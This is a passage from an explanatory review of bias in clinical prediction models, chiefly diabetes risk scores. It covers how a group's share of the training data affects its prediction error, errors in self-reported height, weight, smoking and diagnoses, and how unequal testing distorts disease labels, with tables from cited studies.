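Researchers tested the method on clinical notes from 25,879 adults in intensive care in Boston, predicting who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates even though they died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%). More training data lowered the error in every group and narrowed some of the gaps, so variance was part of the problem but evidently not all of it.

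Researchers trained a model on US census income data to identify high earners, then compared the share it missed among men and among women. The difference between the two shares fell by 40% when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that a difference of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

### How error falls as a group grows

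Three years later, Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for the error in a group g:

error in g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

The first term shrinks as the number of records from the group, n_g, grows. The second shrinks as the total number of records, n, grows, so it covers whatever the model can learn from other people. The remainder, δ, does not shrink, however much data researchers collect. The exponents p and q set how fast the error falls.

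The group term in the diabetes example fits this pattern, with a variance of 0.16 / n_g. Rolf and colleagues derived the same 1 / n_g scaling for a linear model in which the groups share all coefficients except the intercept. Everyone's records help estimate the shared coefficients, but only the group's own records help estimate its intercept.

They then varied the mix of groups in five datasets, keeping the total size fixed. One dataset contained photographs of skin lesions from patients in two groups, under 55 and 55 or over. Overall error rose sharply when the older patients' share fell below 20%. Over the middle range of shares, overall error barely changed, but the errors within each group could change a good deal, which a developer who tracked only overall error would miss.

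In the fitted curves for that dataset, records from younger patients did little to improve predictions for older patients, though older patients' records improved predictions for younger ones. The exponent for older patients was 0.2, so halving the error for them would take about 32 times as many of their records. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking such estimates literally, because quite different curves can fit the same data.

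The formula also suggests how to divide a fixed budget between groups. If the groups are equally hard to predict and error falls as 1 / n_g, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up 25% of the dataset, even if the only goal is the best average performance, because an extra record reduces error more in a group with few records. But this holds only if the model can fit the group separately. In the example without a group term, raising B to 25% of the data would give everyone the same predicted risk, 12.5%.

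### Removing a group's records step by step

If a group's small share of the training data were usually the main cause of its poor predictions, removing its records should make those predictions clearly worse. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tests this on seven datasets, two of them medical. The researchers removed 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data but left the group in the test data. They also withheld the group variable from the models. The table shows the gap in sensitivity between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, averaged over ten runs.

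| Prediction | Group removed | All records kept | 80% removed | 100% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | Women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| High income (Adult) | Unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| No reoffending (Compas) | African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Low local crime rate (Crime) | Ethnic groups other than White | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Employment (Folktables) | Ethnic groups other than White | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
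| Good credit risk (German) | People aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Disease on chest X-ray (NIH) | Women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Skin tumour in photograph (Fitzpatrick17k) | People with very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The gap grew significantly in only two of the eight rows, both for women, and it shrank for unmarried people. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the literature overemphasises under-representation in training data, and they found that wrong labels did much more harm.

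If a gap stays the same when a group's records are removed, the model may still have served that group badly from the start. In the diabetes example, removing every record from group B moves the prediction from 11% to 10%, so B's error grows only from 9 points to 10. An experiment of this kind would show little effect from removing B's records because the model could not make use of them in the first place. Similarly, the 0.36 gap for unmarried people was present even when all their records were included.

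Removing 80% of a group may also leave enough records to train on. Rolf and colleagues count 10,771 women in the training part of the same income dataset, so removing 80% would leave about 2,000. The harm came when the last of the group's records were removed, as expected if error falls steeply with the first records and slowly after that. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation* reports a similar result for software that outlines the prostate on MRI scans. Across training sets with different racial mixes, the study found a significant gap between Black and White patients only when the training data included no Black patients. The test set had only 32 matched pairs, so the study could have missed a smaller gap.

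The chest X-rays are the clearest medical example in the table. Women were 46% of that dataset, so removing them also removed almost half the model's training data, and its sensitivity fell slightly for men too. Another program could identify a patient's sex from the X-ray almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. The disease model could therefore treat women's images differently without a variable for sex, and removing those images took away the data it could use to learn to do so.

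The experiments have other limits. The gap for young credit applicants varied so much between runs that only a large change would have been noticeable. None of the fairness measures checks calibration, which matters most for a risk score. With a cut-off of 50%, for instance, predicted risks of 11% and 15% count as the same prediction. None of the datasets concerned diabetes. Ceccon and colleagues urge readers not to use the results as a blanket excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce, well-labelled records from disadvantaged groups to test models rather than train them.

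### Predicting when a group's share will matter

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict when a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy for that group. They took models already trained on chest X-rays, skin images or online comments and trained them further on 11 mixes of two groups, ranging from 0% to 100% of one group, with the same total number of examples each time. The mix made no difference to accuracy on older patients' chest X-rays, but a model trained on no skin images from one source was almost 10% less accurate on those images.

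Rarity and poor model performance, the usual explanations, did not predict which groups would be sensitive to their share of the training data. Groups that were rare in the original data often gained nothing from a larger share, and the same was true of many of the groups on which the model did worst.

The model's internal representation of patients was a better predictor of how sensitive a group's accuracy was to the mix of patients in the training data. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it makes its final decision. If the numbers for sick women are similar to those for sick men, and likewise for healthy women and men, the network can apply what it learns from one sex to the other. Alloula and colleagues measured the distance between the groups' numbers and found that sensitivity to the mix generally rose with it. They also proved that when the distance is at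 most ε and only the final step is retrained, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it alters overall accuracy.

In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by type of image improved accuracy by two or three percentage points. But the groups were broad, and an average across all non-white patients could hide a difference in one ethnic group. The models also used images and text, so the results may not carry over to a diabetes score with four or five predictors, which may have no way to represent the difference between groups.

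### A postpartum depression model that rebalancing did not fix

Ma, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression*, tested rebalancing on hospital data by discarding records until each group was the same size. They trained a model on the records of 8,994 women who had given birth at a hospital in North Carolina, and counted a woman as depressed if she scored high on a screening questionnaire or had a specific diagnosis code. They then repeated the analysis on a national survey of new mothers.

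| | Hispanic | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: women | 1,483 | 1,960 | 4,600 |
| Hospital: AUC | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.722 |
| Hospital: AUC with 1,200 women per group | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| Survey: women | 6,539 | 7,740 | 33,307 |
| Survey: AUC | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| Survey: AUC with 6,000 women per group | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.714 |

In the hospital data, the gap of 0.009 between Hispanic and White women was not statistically significant, and rebalancing did not change it. The gaps in the survey data were larger and statistically significant. Rebalancing cut the gap between Hispanic and White women there from 0.036 to 0.017, but the model didn't improve for any group, and the gap shrank mainly because the model got worse for White women.

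The survey result separates the effect of a group's share of the records from the effect of its size, because Hispanic women went from 14% of the records to a third while their number fell only slightly. If their small share had been lowering their AUC, it should have gone up. The study can't show what effect adding records from several thousand more Hispanic women would have had, because discarding White women's records adds no information about anyone else. Other ways of rebalancing existing records may do no better. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) found that copying or upweighting small groups' records did not consistently raise AUC within groups for heart failure models.

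Ma and colleagues suspect that the labels cause the gap. Only 57% of Hispanic women at the hospital had been screened for depression, compared with 68% of all women, and 13% of those in the final dataset counted as depressed, compared with 22% overall. Missed screening is a plausible explanation for the gap at the hospital, but it cannot explain the gap in the survey, where the label came from women's own answers to two questions. Hispanic women might report symptoms less readily, or the survey's questions might capture less of what puts them at risk, which would be noise in Chen and colleagues' sense.

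### When a small share gets the blame

A group's small share of the data does not always explain a weak result. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, who were 9% of the data, but 0.91 for Asian patients (2%) and 0.97 for Hispanic patients (3%). They concluded that the make-up of the data could not fully explain the differences. Of the gaps they tested, only the one between White and Black patients was statistically significant. Roller and colleagues used the same hospital database as Chen and colleagues, so the strong results for Hispanic patients in the two studies are not independent.

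Outcomes in some groups may be inherently harder to predict. *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions* reports that children's blood glucose was harder to forecast than adults'. Adding more children to the training data would help only if the model had too few to learn from. If children's glucose depends more on factors the sensor can't record, the model needs new predictors.

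A model may still perform well for a group with little training data because that group resembles the other patients. In *How do deep-learning models generalize across populations?*, models that detect chronic obstructive pulmonary disease performed about equally well for Black and White patients, regardless of the racial mix of the training data. Models trained on both groups performed better than those trained on White patients alone.

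Chen and colleagues' learning curves can help a developer tell these cases apart. The developer trains the model repeatedly with more and more of B's records and measures the error in B each time. If the error is still falling when the records run out, the model has too few records from B, and adding more should help. More records won't help if the error has levelled off. The developer can then add a group term to the model. If this moves B's predicted risks closer to the rates observed in B, the model was applying A's pattern to B. If B's predictions are already well calibrated and its error is still high, the likely cause is noise.

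These checks also require enough members of B in the test data, and a group that is scarce in the training data is usually scarce in the test data. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the 95% confidence interval for a heart model's accuracy was 21 percentage points wide for White patients and between 67 and 100 points wide for the other racial and ethnic groups.

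## Self-reported variables and their errors

Many of the variables in diabetes models come from people's own answers, including their weight, exercise, smoking and whether a doctor has ever told them they have high blood pressure. People get some of these answers wrong, and some groups do so more often than others. The calculations in the previous section didn't account for these errors because they assumed that every patient's record was correct.

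### Why models rely on people's answers

Some risk scores rely on self-reported answers because a score that needs a blood test is not much help in deciding who should have one. People can also answer questions in a pharmacy or on a phone, where nobody can take their blood.

Asking people their height and weight is also cheaper than measuring them, which makes larger surveys possible. Flegal, Ogden and colleagues compared American surveys from 1999 to 2016 in *Comparisons of Self-Reported and Measured Height and Weight, BMI, and Obesity Prevalence*. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which examines people in mobile centres, provided data on about 43,000 adults, while the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), which interviews people by telephone, provided data on 6.2 million. *Self-reported height and weight* adds that examinations take up participants'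 time, which can make people less willing to take part. A study that measures everyone may therefore have more accurate data but a less representative sample.

### Height and weight

NHANES interviewers ask people their height and weight at home, and examiners measure both some weeks later. Merrill and Richardson (2009), in *Validity of Self-Reported Height, Weight, and Body Mass Index*, compared the two for 16,814 people aged 16 or over. On average, men overstated their height by 1.2 cm and their weight by 0.3 kg. Women overstated their height by 0.7 cm and understated their weight by 1.4 kg. The table shows the resulting error in BMI (reported minus measured):

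| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Aged 16–29 | −0.21 | −0.94 |
| Aged 80 or over | −0.85 | −1.08 |
| White | −0.37 | −0.76 |
| Black | −0.24 | −0.99 |
| Hispanic | −0.22 | −0.91 |
| Underweight | +0.97 | +0.32 |
| Obese | −1.05 | −1.58 |

Men aged 80 or over overstated their height by 3.9 cm, probably because they gave the height they had when they were younger. The differences between ethnic groups were small and not statistically significant.

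In *Validation of self-reported height and weight in a large, nationwide cohort* (Hodge, Shah and colleagues, 2020), men made the larger error, understating their BMI by 0.64 compared with 0.38 for women. The men were more often obese than the women, which may explain the difference. Ethnicity again made no significant difference.

Gaston, Kendrick and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement between self-reported and measured weight, height, and derived BMI*, studied 18,368 American women. Black women understated their BMI by 0.37 on average, White women by 0.27 and Latina women by 0.26. The errors also varied more among Black women. Among college graduates, about 95% of the errors were between −2.6 and +2.1 for White women and between −3.8 and +2.9 for Black women. Some of that extra variation may be real change in weight, because Black women more often waited over a month between the interview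 and the examination.

Self-reporting errors seem to be larger in BRFSS, a telephone survey, than in NHANES, where participants know they will be weighed. According to Flegal and colleagues, obesity rates based on NHANES participants' own answers were 3.1 percentage points too low for men and 4.2 points too low for women. BRFSS rates were lower by another 2.7 points for men and 5.7 points for women. Measured obesity was more common in women than in men, but the telephone answers showed the opposite. Some of the gap between the surveys may come from who takes part, since fewer than half of the people BRFSS tried to reach in 2016 responded.

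### What random and systematic errors do to a model

Suppose true BMI has a standard deviation of 6, and people's reports vary around their true BMI with a standard deviation of 2, too high as often as too low. A line fitted to reported BMI will then be flatter than one fitted to true BMI:

share of the slope kept = variance of true BMI / (variance of true BMI + variance of the error) = 6² / (6² + 2²) = 36 / 40 = 90%

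This is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression. If each unit of BMI adds 0.10 to the log odds of diabetes, the model will estimate about 0.09. For someone 10 units above the average, it will estimate about 2.5 times the average person's odds instead of the correct 2.7. With an error of 3 instead of 2, the model would keep only 80% of the slope. BMI would therefore look like a weaker risk factor in a group that reports it less accurately, even if it raised the risk just as much.

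Self-reported BMI may flatten the slope less than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that reporting errors are unrelated to true BMI, but heavier people understate their BMI by more. This narrows the range of reported BMI, which makes the slope steeper. The standard deviations that Gaston and colleagues published imply that the flattening and steepening roughly cancel out among both White and Black women who graduated from college.

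Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012), in *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*, simulated errors in the self-reported height and weight used by a Canadian model that predicts diabetes from BMI. The AUC fell by less than 0.02 as long as real differences between people accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the reported values. With the largest random errors they tried, the AUC for men fell from 0.69 to 0.55.

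Systematic errors, which push most answers the same way, can move people across a cut-off. For example, a woman who is 163 cm tall and weighs 68 kg has a BMI of 25.6. If she overstates her height by 1 cm and understates her weight by 1.5 kg, her reported BMI is 24.7, and she gets no BMI points on a risk score that starts awarding them at 25. Hodge and colleagues found that about 15% of overweight men and 14% of overweight women had a self-reported BMI below 25. In a Belgian survey, self-reports identified only 69% of people with obesity, according to *Using random-forest multiple imputation to address bias of self-reported anthropometric measures*.

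Systematic errors in self-reported BMI barely affect the AUC, because the order of the predictions stays almost the same when everyone's BMI shifts by a similar amount. When Rosella and colleagues set everyone's reported weight 1.5 kg too low, the average predicted ten-year risk fell by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a substantial drop, since only 9.2% of the men and 7.4% of the women in the original data developed diabetes. Yet even much larger systematic errors lowered the AUC by no more than 0.01.

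Errors in self-reported weight matter less when a model is trained on self-reported weights and also used with them, because the fitted coefficients adjust for the average error. They matter more when the model is trained on measured weights but used with self-reported ones, or when one group understates its weight more than another. A model trained on NHANES measurements and then used with weights reported by telephone would tend to underestimate risk, probably more for women than for men.

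### Physical activity, smoking and family history

People misreport exercise far more than weight. In the 2005–2006 NHANES, 60–63% of adults in their sixties reported enough activity to meet the guidelines, but only 9–26% met them according to the motion sensors (accelerometers) they wore. Among people aged 70 or over, the figures were 47–51% and 6–10%, as *Objective Measurement of Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior Among US Adults* reports. The sensor figures span a wide range partly because researchers disagree about how much movement counts as moderate exercise.

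*Device-Measured and Self-Reported Active Travel Associations with Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors* compares self-reports with sensor measurements in 598 adults, 42% of them Hispanic. They reported 148 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day, while their sensors recorded 21. The self-reported daily figure is nearly equal to the 150 minutes usually recommended for a whole week.

Researchers can check answers about smoking by measuring cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. In *Sociodemographic characteristics and diabetes predict invalid self-reported non-smoking*, Fisher, Taylor and colleagues (2007) used cotinine in the blood to identify 1,483 American smokers aged 45 or over. About 6% of them had said they did not smoke. The share was 12.6% among those aged 65 or over and 3.6% among younger smokers. It was 8.5% among Black smokers and 5.8% among White smokers.

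The most important figure for a diabetes model is that 15% of smokers with diagnosed diabetes denied smoking, compared with 5% of other smokers. It rests on only 19 people, but it is plausible because doctors tell patients with diabetes to quit smoking. If the pattern is real, the error depends on the diabetes label. Smokers with diabetes are more likely than other smokers to be recorded as non-smokers, which makes smoking look less closely linked to diabetes than it is.

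In some countries, women are especially likely to hide smoking. *Verifying the accuracy of self-reported smoking behavior in female volunteer soldiers* cites a Korean survey in which 6.6% of women said they smoked but 14.5% tested positive for cotinine. In Canada the two figures were almost the same, at 18.6% and 19.0%. *A comparison of self-reported to cotinine-detected smoking status among adults in Georgia* reports that in the country of Georgia, 5% of women said they smoked and 12% tested positive, compared with 50% and 55% of men. A smoking coefficient estimated in Canada may therefore work poorly for Korean women, even if tobacco harms them just as much.

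Family history is harder to check, because researchers would need the relatives' medical records or blood samples. People can report a relative's diabetes only if the relative knows about it and has told them. Because so many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, many of their relatives will unknowingly report no family history when they have one. This error is probably more common in poorer countries, where most undiagnosed people live.

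### "A doctor told me I have it"

Many scores use people's answers to whether a doctor has ever told them that they have high blood pressure. In the latest American survey by the National Center for Health Statistics, 48% of adults had high blood pressure, but only 60% of them knew. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that men were more likely than women to have it and less likely to know. In telephone interviews, only about 30% of American adults report a diagnosis, according to *Prevalence of Self-Reported Hypertension and Antihypertensive Medication Use Among Adults*.

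Awareness is lower still in some other countries. In the Belgian survey, 41% of men and 51% of women with high blood pressure reported it. The figure was 35% in Saudi Arabia, according to *Prevalence and risk factors of hypertension in Saudi Arabia*. Awareness also varies with age. *Trends in hypertension prevalence, awareness, treatment, and control in the Thai population* estimates that among Thai adults with high blood pressure, those aged 60 or over had about five times the odds of knowing they had it as those aged 20 to 39. Racial differences in awareness in the United States remain poorly characterised, according to Ibrahim, Awad and colleagues (2026) in *Trends in unawareness of cardiovascular disease risk factors*.

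People are often better at reporting what a doctor has told them than these figures suggest. In a group of young American adults, everyone whose doctor had diagnosed high blood pressure said so, according to *Validation of self-reported hypertension in young adults*. The larger problem is that a "no" answer can mean that a person's blood pressure is normal or that nobody has checked it. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may therefore get a lower diabetes risk score and be less likely to get a blood test.

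Some people don't report a condition even when they are being treated for it. Among Americans taking statins, which lower cholesterol, 17.6% did not report having high cholesterol or taking the drug, according to *Lack of Awareness of Own Hypercholesterolemia or Statin Medication*. The share rose with age, from 12% among people aged 20 to 40 to 26% among those over 75.

People who say they have diabetes are usually right. *Personal Characteristics Effects on Validation of Self-reported Type 2 Diabetes* describes a survey of 4,322 people in Shanghai, where glucose tests or medication confirmed 578 of 608 such reports (95%). *Validity of Diabetes Self-Reports in the Saku Diabetes Study* notes that medical records confirmed 94% of self-reports in a large Japanese study.

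A "no" is less reliable than a "yes". In Shanghai, 225 of the 803 people with diabetes (28%) said they did not have it. In São Paulo the figure was 36%, and older adults were about twice as likely as younger ones to report their diabetes correctly, according to *Validation of self-reported diabetes in a representative sample of São Paulo city*. These figures combine people who forgot or hid a diagnosis with people who were never diagnosed, and the second group may well be much larger. *Incidence of Type 2 Diabetes in Japan* reports that the Japanese studies could check answers only for people who had laboratory results, so the accuracy of answers from people who skip health checks is unknown.

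In the Shanghai survey, people with a diabetic parent or sibling were better than average at reporting their own diabetes. This suggests that if researchers use self-reports as the label, they will miss a smaller share of cases among people with a family history, and family history will look like a stronger risk factor than it is.

### Ethnicity

Ethnicity can be a predictor in a model, and researchers also need it to check whether the model works equally well for different groups. In a medical record, it may be the patient's own answer or a staff member's guess.

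GP and hospital records in England agree on ethnicity for 93.3% of patients, according to *Completeness, agreement, and representativeness of ethnicity recording*. But the high rate is mostly due to White patients, and agreement was particularly low for people recorded as "mixed" or "other". American studies that compared records with people's own answers have found larger errors:

- In a survey of 117 patients at an academic medical centre, the record had the wrong race for 13% and the wrong ethnicity for 6% (*Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*).
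- In *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation*, 48% of participants described themselves as White, but the records listed only 33% as White.
- At a children's hospital in Kansas City, 27% of patients had two or more races or ethnicities according to a survey, compared with 12% in the records (*Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*).
- In a children's emergency department, the records were wrong for 8 of 104 White children and 4 of 54 Black children, but for all 15 non-Hispanic children of more than one race (*Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*).

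Even a small error rate can distort the figures for a small group. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people, 900 belong to group A, where 10% have diabetes, and 100 belong to group B, where 20% do. If staff record 5% of each group as belonging to the other, the records will list 140 people as B, 45 of whom belong to A. The recorded diabetes rate for B will be 16.8% instead of 20%, and the recorded difference between the groups will be about a third smaller than the true one, even though 95% of the group labels are correct.

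Broad ethnic categories can hide differences in how accurately people report other facts. *Validation of Obesity Status Based on Self-Reported Data* studied migrant domestic workers in Macao, defining overweight as a BMI of 23 or more. Self-reported data identified 64% of overweight Filipina women and 79% of overweight Indonesian women. A dataset that listed both groups as "Asian" would show only the average across them.

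Broad racial categories make errors in self-reported BMI harder to correct. Researchers can use examination data to estimate how much a group misreports its BMI and adjust for it. But NHANES puts American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial people into "Other", so *Cause-specific years of life lost attributable to non-optimal body mass index* had to use a correction estimated from several groups combined.

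### From an examination survey to a telephone survey

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026), Pall, Yadav and colleagues trained a diabetes model on NHANES and tested it on BRFSS. The model combines many small decision trees and uses eight predictors: age, sex, ethnicity, BMI, smoking, physical activity, history of heart attack, and history of stroke.

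| | NHANES (training) | BRFSS (test) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15,685 | 1,285,783 |
| Who counts as having diabetes | Anyone with a high blood result, a reported diagnosis or diabetes medication | Anyone who reports a diagnosis |
| Share with diabetes | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Average age | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| Average BMI | 29.7 | 28.5 |
| Physically active | 25.4% | 75.8% |
| AUC | 0.794 | 0.717 |

Americans appeared three times as active in one survey as in the other, but their activity can't really have differed that much, since both surveys covered the same country in overlapping years. Pall and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the surveys measured activity. This matters because activity influenced the model's predictions more than anything except age and BMI.

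Ethnicity was missing for 44.2% of BRFSS respondents, so the researchers did not compare the model's performance between ethnic groups. Yet ethnicity was the model's fourth most influential predictor. Their stated rule was to replace a missing category with the most common one. If they applied this rule to ethnicity, they assigned many of these respondents the wrong ethnicity.

Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. It reports an AUC of 0.723 for men and 0.712 for women, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.142). But the 95% confidence intervals, 0.721–0.725 and 0.710–0.714, don't overlap. If the intervals are correct, the p-value should be far below 0.001. The difference is small either way, but readers can't tell whether the p-value or the intervals are wrong.

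The model also overestimated risk. Among the tenth of respondents with the highest predicted risks, predictions were above 50%, but only 40–45% reported diabetes. The average squared difference between prediction and outcome was 0.123, while it would have been 0.115 if everyone had been given the same risk of 13.3%. The researchers gave people with diabetes extra weight in training, which pushes predicted risks up, so errors in people's answers may not be the main cause of the overestimation.

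The study also cannot show how much of the fall in AUC comes from self-reported predictors. The label changed too, since BRFSS counts people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy. The respondents were also older, and the model did worst among people aged 60 or over, for whom age is less useful for telling patients apart. NHANES could help separate these causes because it has reported and measured weights, as well as reported diagnoses and blood results, for the same people. Researchers could replace the measured weights with the reported ones, then the full label with the reported diagnoses, and measure the fall in AUC after each change.

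## Diagnostic variables and the patients who were never tested

To train a diabetes model, researchers have to decide which people in the data count as having diabetes. The evidence can be a diagnosis code, a prescription for a glucose-lowering drug, a laboratory result above the diagnostic threshold, or the person's own report of a diagnosis. Researchers normally count people with none of these as healthy, even if nobody has ever tested them.

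### How a record becomes a label

Each kind of evidence for diabetes misses some people who have it. Diagnosis codes miss some people with abnormal results because clinicians don't always enter a code. Prescriptions miss people who control their glucose through diet, and they can wrongly count people without diabetes because some diabetes drugs also treat obesity. Laboratory results and self-reports both miss people who were never tested.

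*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) could measure what health records miss because UK Biobank tested the blood of nearly all its volunteers when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a need. The researchers linked 186,449 volunteers to their GP and hospital records. Among the 6,663 with an HbA1c of 6.5% or more, 19% had no diabetes code or prescription and had not reported the disease themselves. This share was 32% among those with poor kidney function and 62% among those with haemoglobin low enough to indicate anaemia.

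Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the usual labelling rule as a product:

label = true disease status × tested

Each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so an untested sick person gets a 0, just like a healthy person. Researchers use this rule because a model trained only on tested patients may work only for the small fraction of patients who get tested, as Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*.

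### Two groups with the same amount of disease

If nobody receives a false diagnosis, the share of a group with the disease on record is

recorded prevalence = true prevalence × chance of detection

Suppose 15% of the people in each of two groups, A and B, have diabetes, but doctors detect 80% of the cases in A and only 60% of those in B.

| | True prevalence | Chance of detection | Recorded prevalence |
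|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Group B | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| Group B, if its true prevalence were 20% | 20% | 60% | 12% |

A model with a group term would predict a lower risk of diabetes for B than for A, although diabetes is equally common in both groups. If the groups were alike in every other way and a clinic tested everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, it would test all of A and none of B. Fewer diagnoses in B would then enter the records, and a model trained on those records would underestimate B's risk even more.

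The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The model would look well calibrated, because 9% of B do have a recorded diagnosis. In the table's last row, diabetes is a third more common in B than in A, but the records show no difference.

The model can learn the false difference only if it has some information about group membership, such as ethnicity or a postcode. If the groups were the same size, a model without any such information would predict a risk of 10.5% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both groups.

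### Undiagnosed diabetes by ethnic group

Undiagnosed diabetes is much more common in some ethnic groups than in others. *Ethnic differences in prevalence of actionable HbA1c levels in UK Biobank* used the same blood tests to count undiagnosed cases. Among women aged 55 to 64, 0.6% of White women had undiagnosed diabetes, compared with 4.7% of South Asian, 4.2% of Black and 2.4% of Chinese women. The Chinese figure is based on only seven cases.

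But these percentages are shares of all the women in each group, and a group can have many undiagnosed cases simply because it has a lot of diabetes. The chance of detection depends on the share of a group's *cases* that doctors have found. Jeong and colleagues report this for people whose blood results were in the disease range:

| Group | Diabetes on record | Anaemia on record |
|---|---|---|
| White | 82% | 36% |
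| Non-White | 78% | 57% |
| Least deprived fifth | 80% | 34% |
| Most deprived fifth | 81% | 45% |

For diabetes, the gap is small by ethnicity and almost absent by deprivation. If the true prevalence were 15% in both ethnic groups, the recorded figures would be 12.3% and 11.7%, a much smaller false difference than in the example above. For anaemia, doctors had recorded a larger share of the cases among non-White and poorer people. Inherited blood disorders, which are more common in non-White people and count as anaemia in the records, explained only a small part of a similar ethnic gap in later diagnoses.

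These results may not apply to the whole population. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better off than average, and its "non-White" group combines people of very different origins. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of around 30% of type 2 diabetes cases in England being undiagnosed, compared with 19% in UK Biobank.

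The chance that a person's diabetes was detected varied far more with their contact with the health service than with their ethnicity. Jeong and colleagues used age, GP visits, prescriptions and similar data to predict which people with a high HbA1c would have diabetes on record. Of the tenth with the lowest predicted chance, 20% had diabetes on record, compared with 98% of the tenth with the highest. Part of this difference is circular, because people visit their GP more often after a diagnosis. Still, comparing detection only between ethnic groups would miss most of the variation.

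Detection also changes over time. *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023* combines blood tests with people's reports of a diagnosis. In 2001–2002, 6.5% of American adults had diagnosed diabetes and 4.4% had undiagnosed diabetes, so about 60% of those with the disease had been diagnosed. By 2021–2023 the figures were 10.8% and 4.3%, or about 72% diagnosed. Part of the rise in recorded diabetes therefore came from better detection, and a model trained on older records would have learned from labels that missed a larger share of cases.

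### When unequal testing makes a model worse

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical statisticians have long studied a related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens asked when unequal testing would make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. They call a difference in testing rates "disparate censorship", and they call a group undertested if its members are less likely to be tested than people at the same risk in another group.

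They simulated patients with ten predictors and gave the disease to everyone whose risk score was 5 or more. In the simulation, doctors tested everyone whose score reached a testing threshold, but few people below it. When this threshold was also 5, doctors missed no cases. The researchers then raised it in steps to 7 for one group, so doctors missed more and more of that group's cases.

When the group with the higher average risk went untested, the gap in AUC between the groups widened as the threshold rose. The gap never exceeded 0.01 when the lower-risk group went untested, even if doctors missed almost all of that group's cases. Most of the sick patients were in the higher-risk group, so missing its cases did more damage to the training data. This is a concern for diabetes models because several groups with high rates of diabetes also have less access to care.

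Gaps also appeared when a disease had different signs in different groups but doctors used the same signs for everyone to decide whom to test. Heart attacks, for example, can cause different symptoms in women and men. A doctor who looks for the typical male symptoms will miss some women at high risk and test others at low risk, so the recorded cases give a distorted picture of which women are ill.

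Unequal testing caused no gap between two groups if they had the same predictors and the same risks, and the model was not given group membership. But Chang, Sjoding and Wiens measured only how well the model ranked patients. In the example with groups A and B, the model could rank people well within each group and still underestimate the risk for everyone in B.

They then looked for unequal testing in a Boston hospital's records and found that Black patients were less likely than White patients to get several common tests. Two years later, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) checked how much of this was due to other differences between the patients. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, they matched Black and White emergency patients in Boston and Michigan on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. In Boston, the gap in blood count testing shrank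 from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients were still slightly more likely to get a metabolic panel (63.2% against 61.7%), but Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test, which detects heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%).

Gaps of this size would barely change a diabetes model. A metabolic panel measures glucose, and if it were the only way to find diabetes and 15% of both groups had the disease, the recorded prevalence would be 9.5% for White patients and 9.3% for Black patients. Matching may hide some unequal treatment, for instance if nurses judge Black patients' complaints to be less urgent, but the researchers got similar results when they didn't match on urgency. The study also covers only people who reached an emergency department, and much of the inequality in diabetes testing probably arises earlier, among people who rarely see a doctor.

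Training only on tested patients would avoid false negatives in the labels, but it can cause a different error. Suppose doctors test slim young men who are always thirsty, and the records don't mention the thirst. Diabetes will be more common among slim young men with a test result than among slim young men in general, so a model trained on the tested men will overestimate the risk for those who weren't tested. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes this mechanism for heart disease, where doctors choose whom to test partly on information that the model doesn't have.

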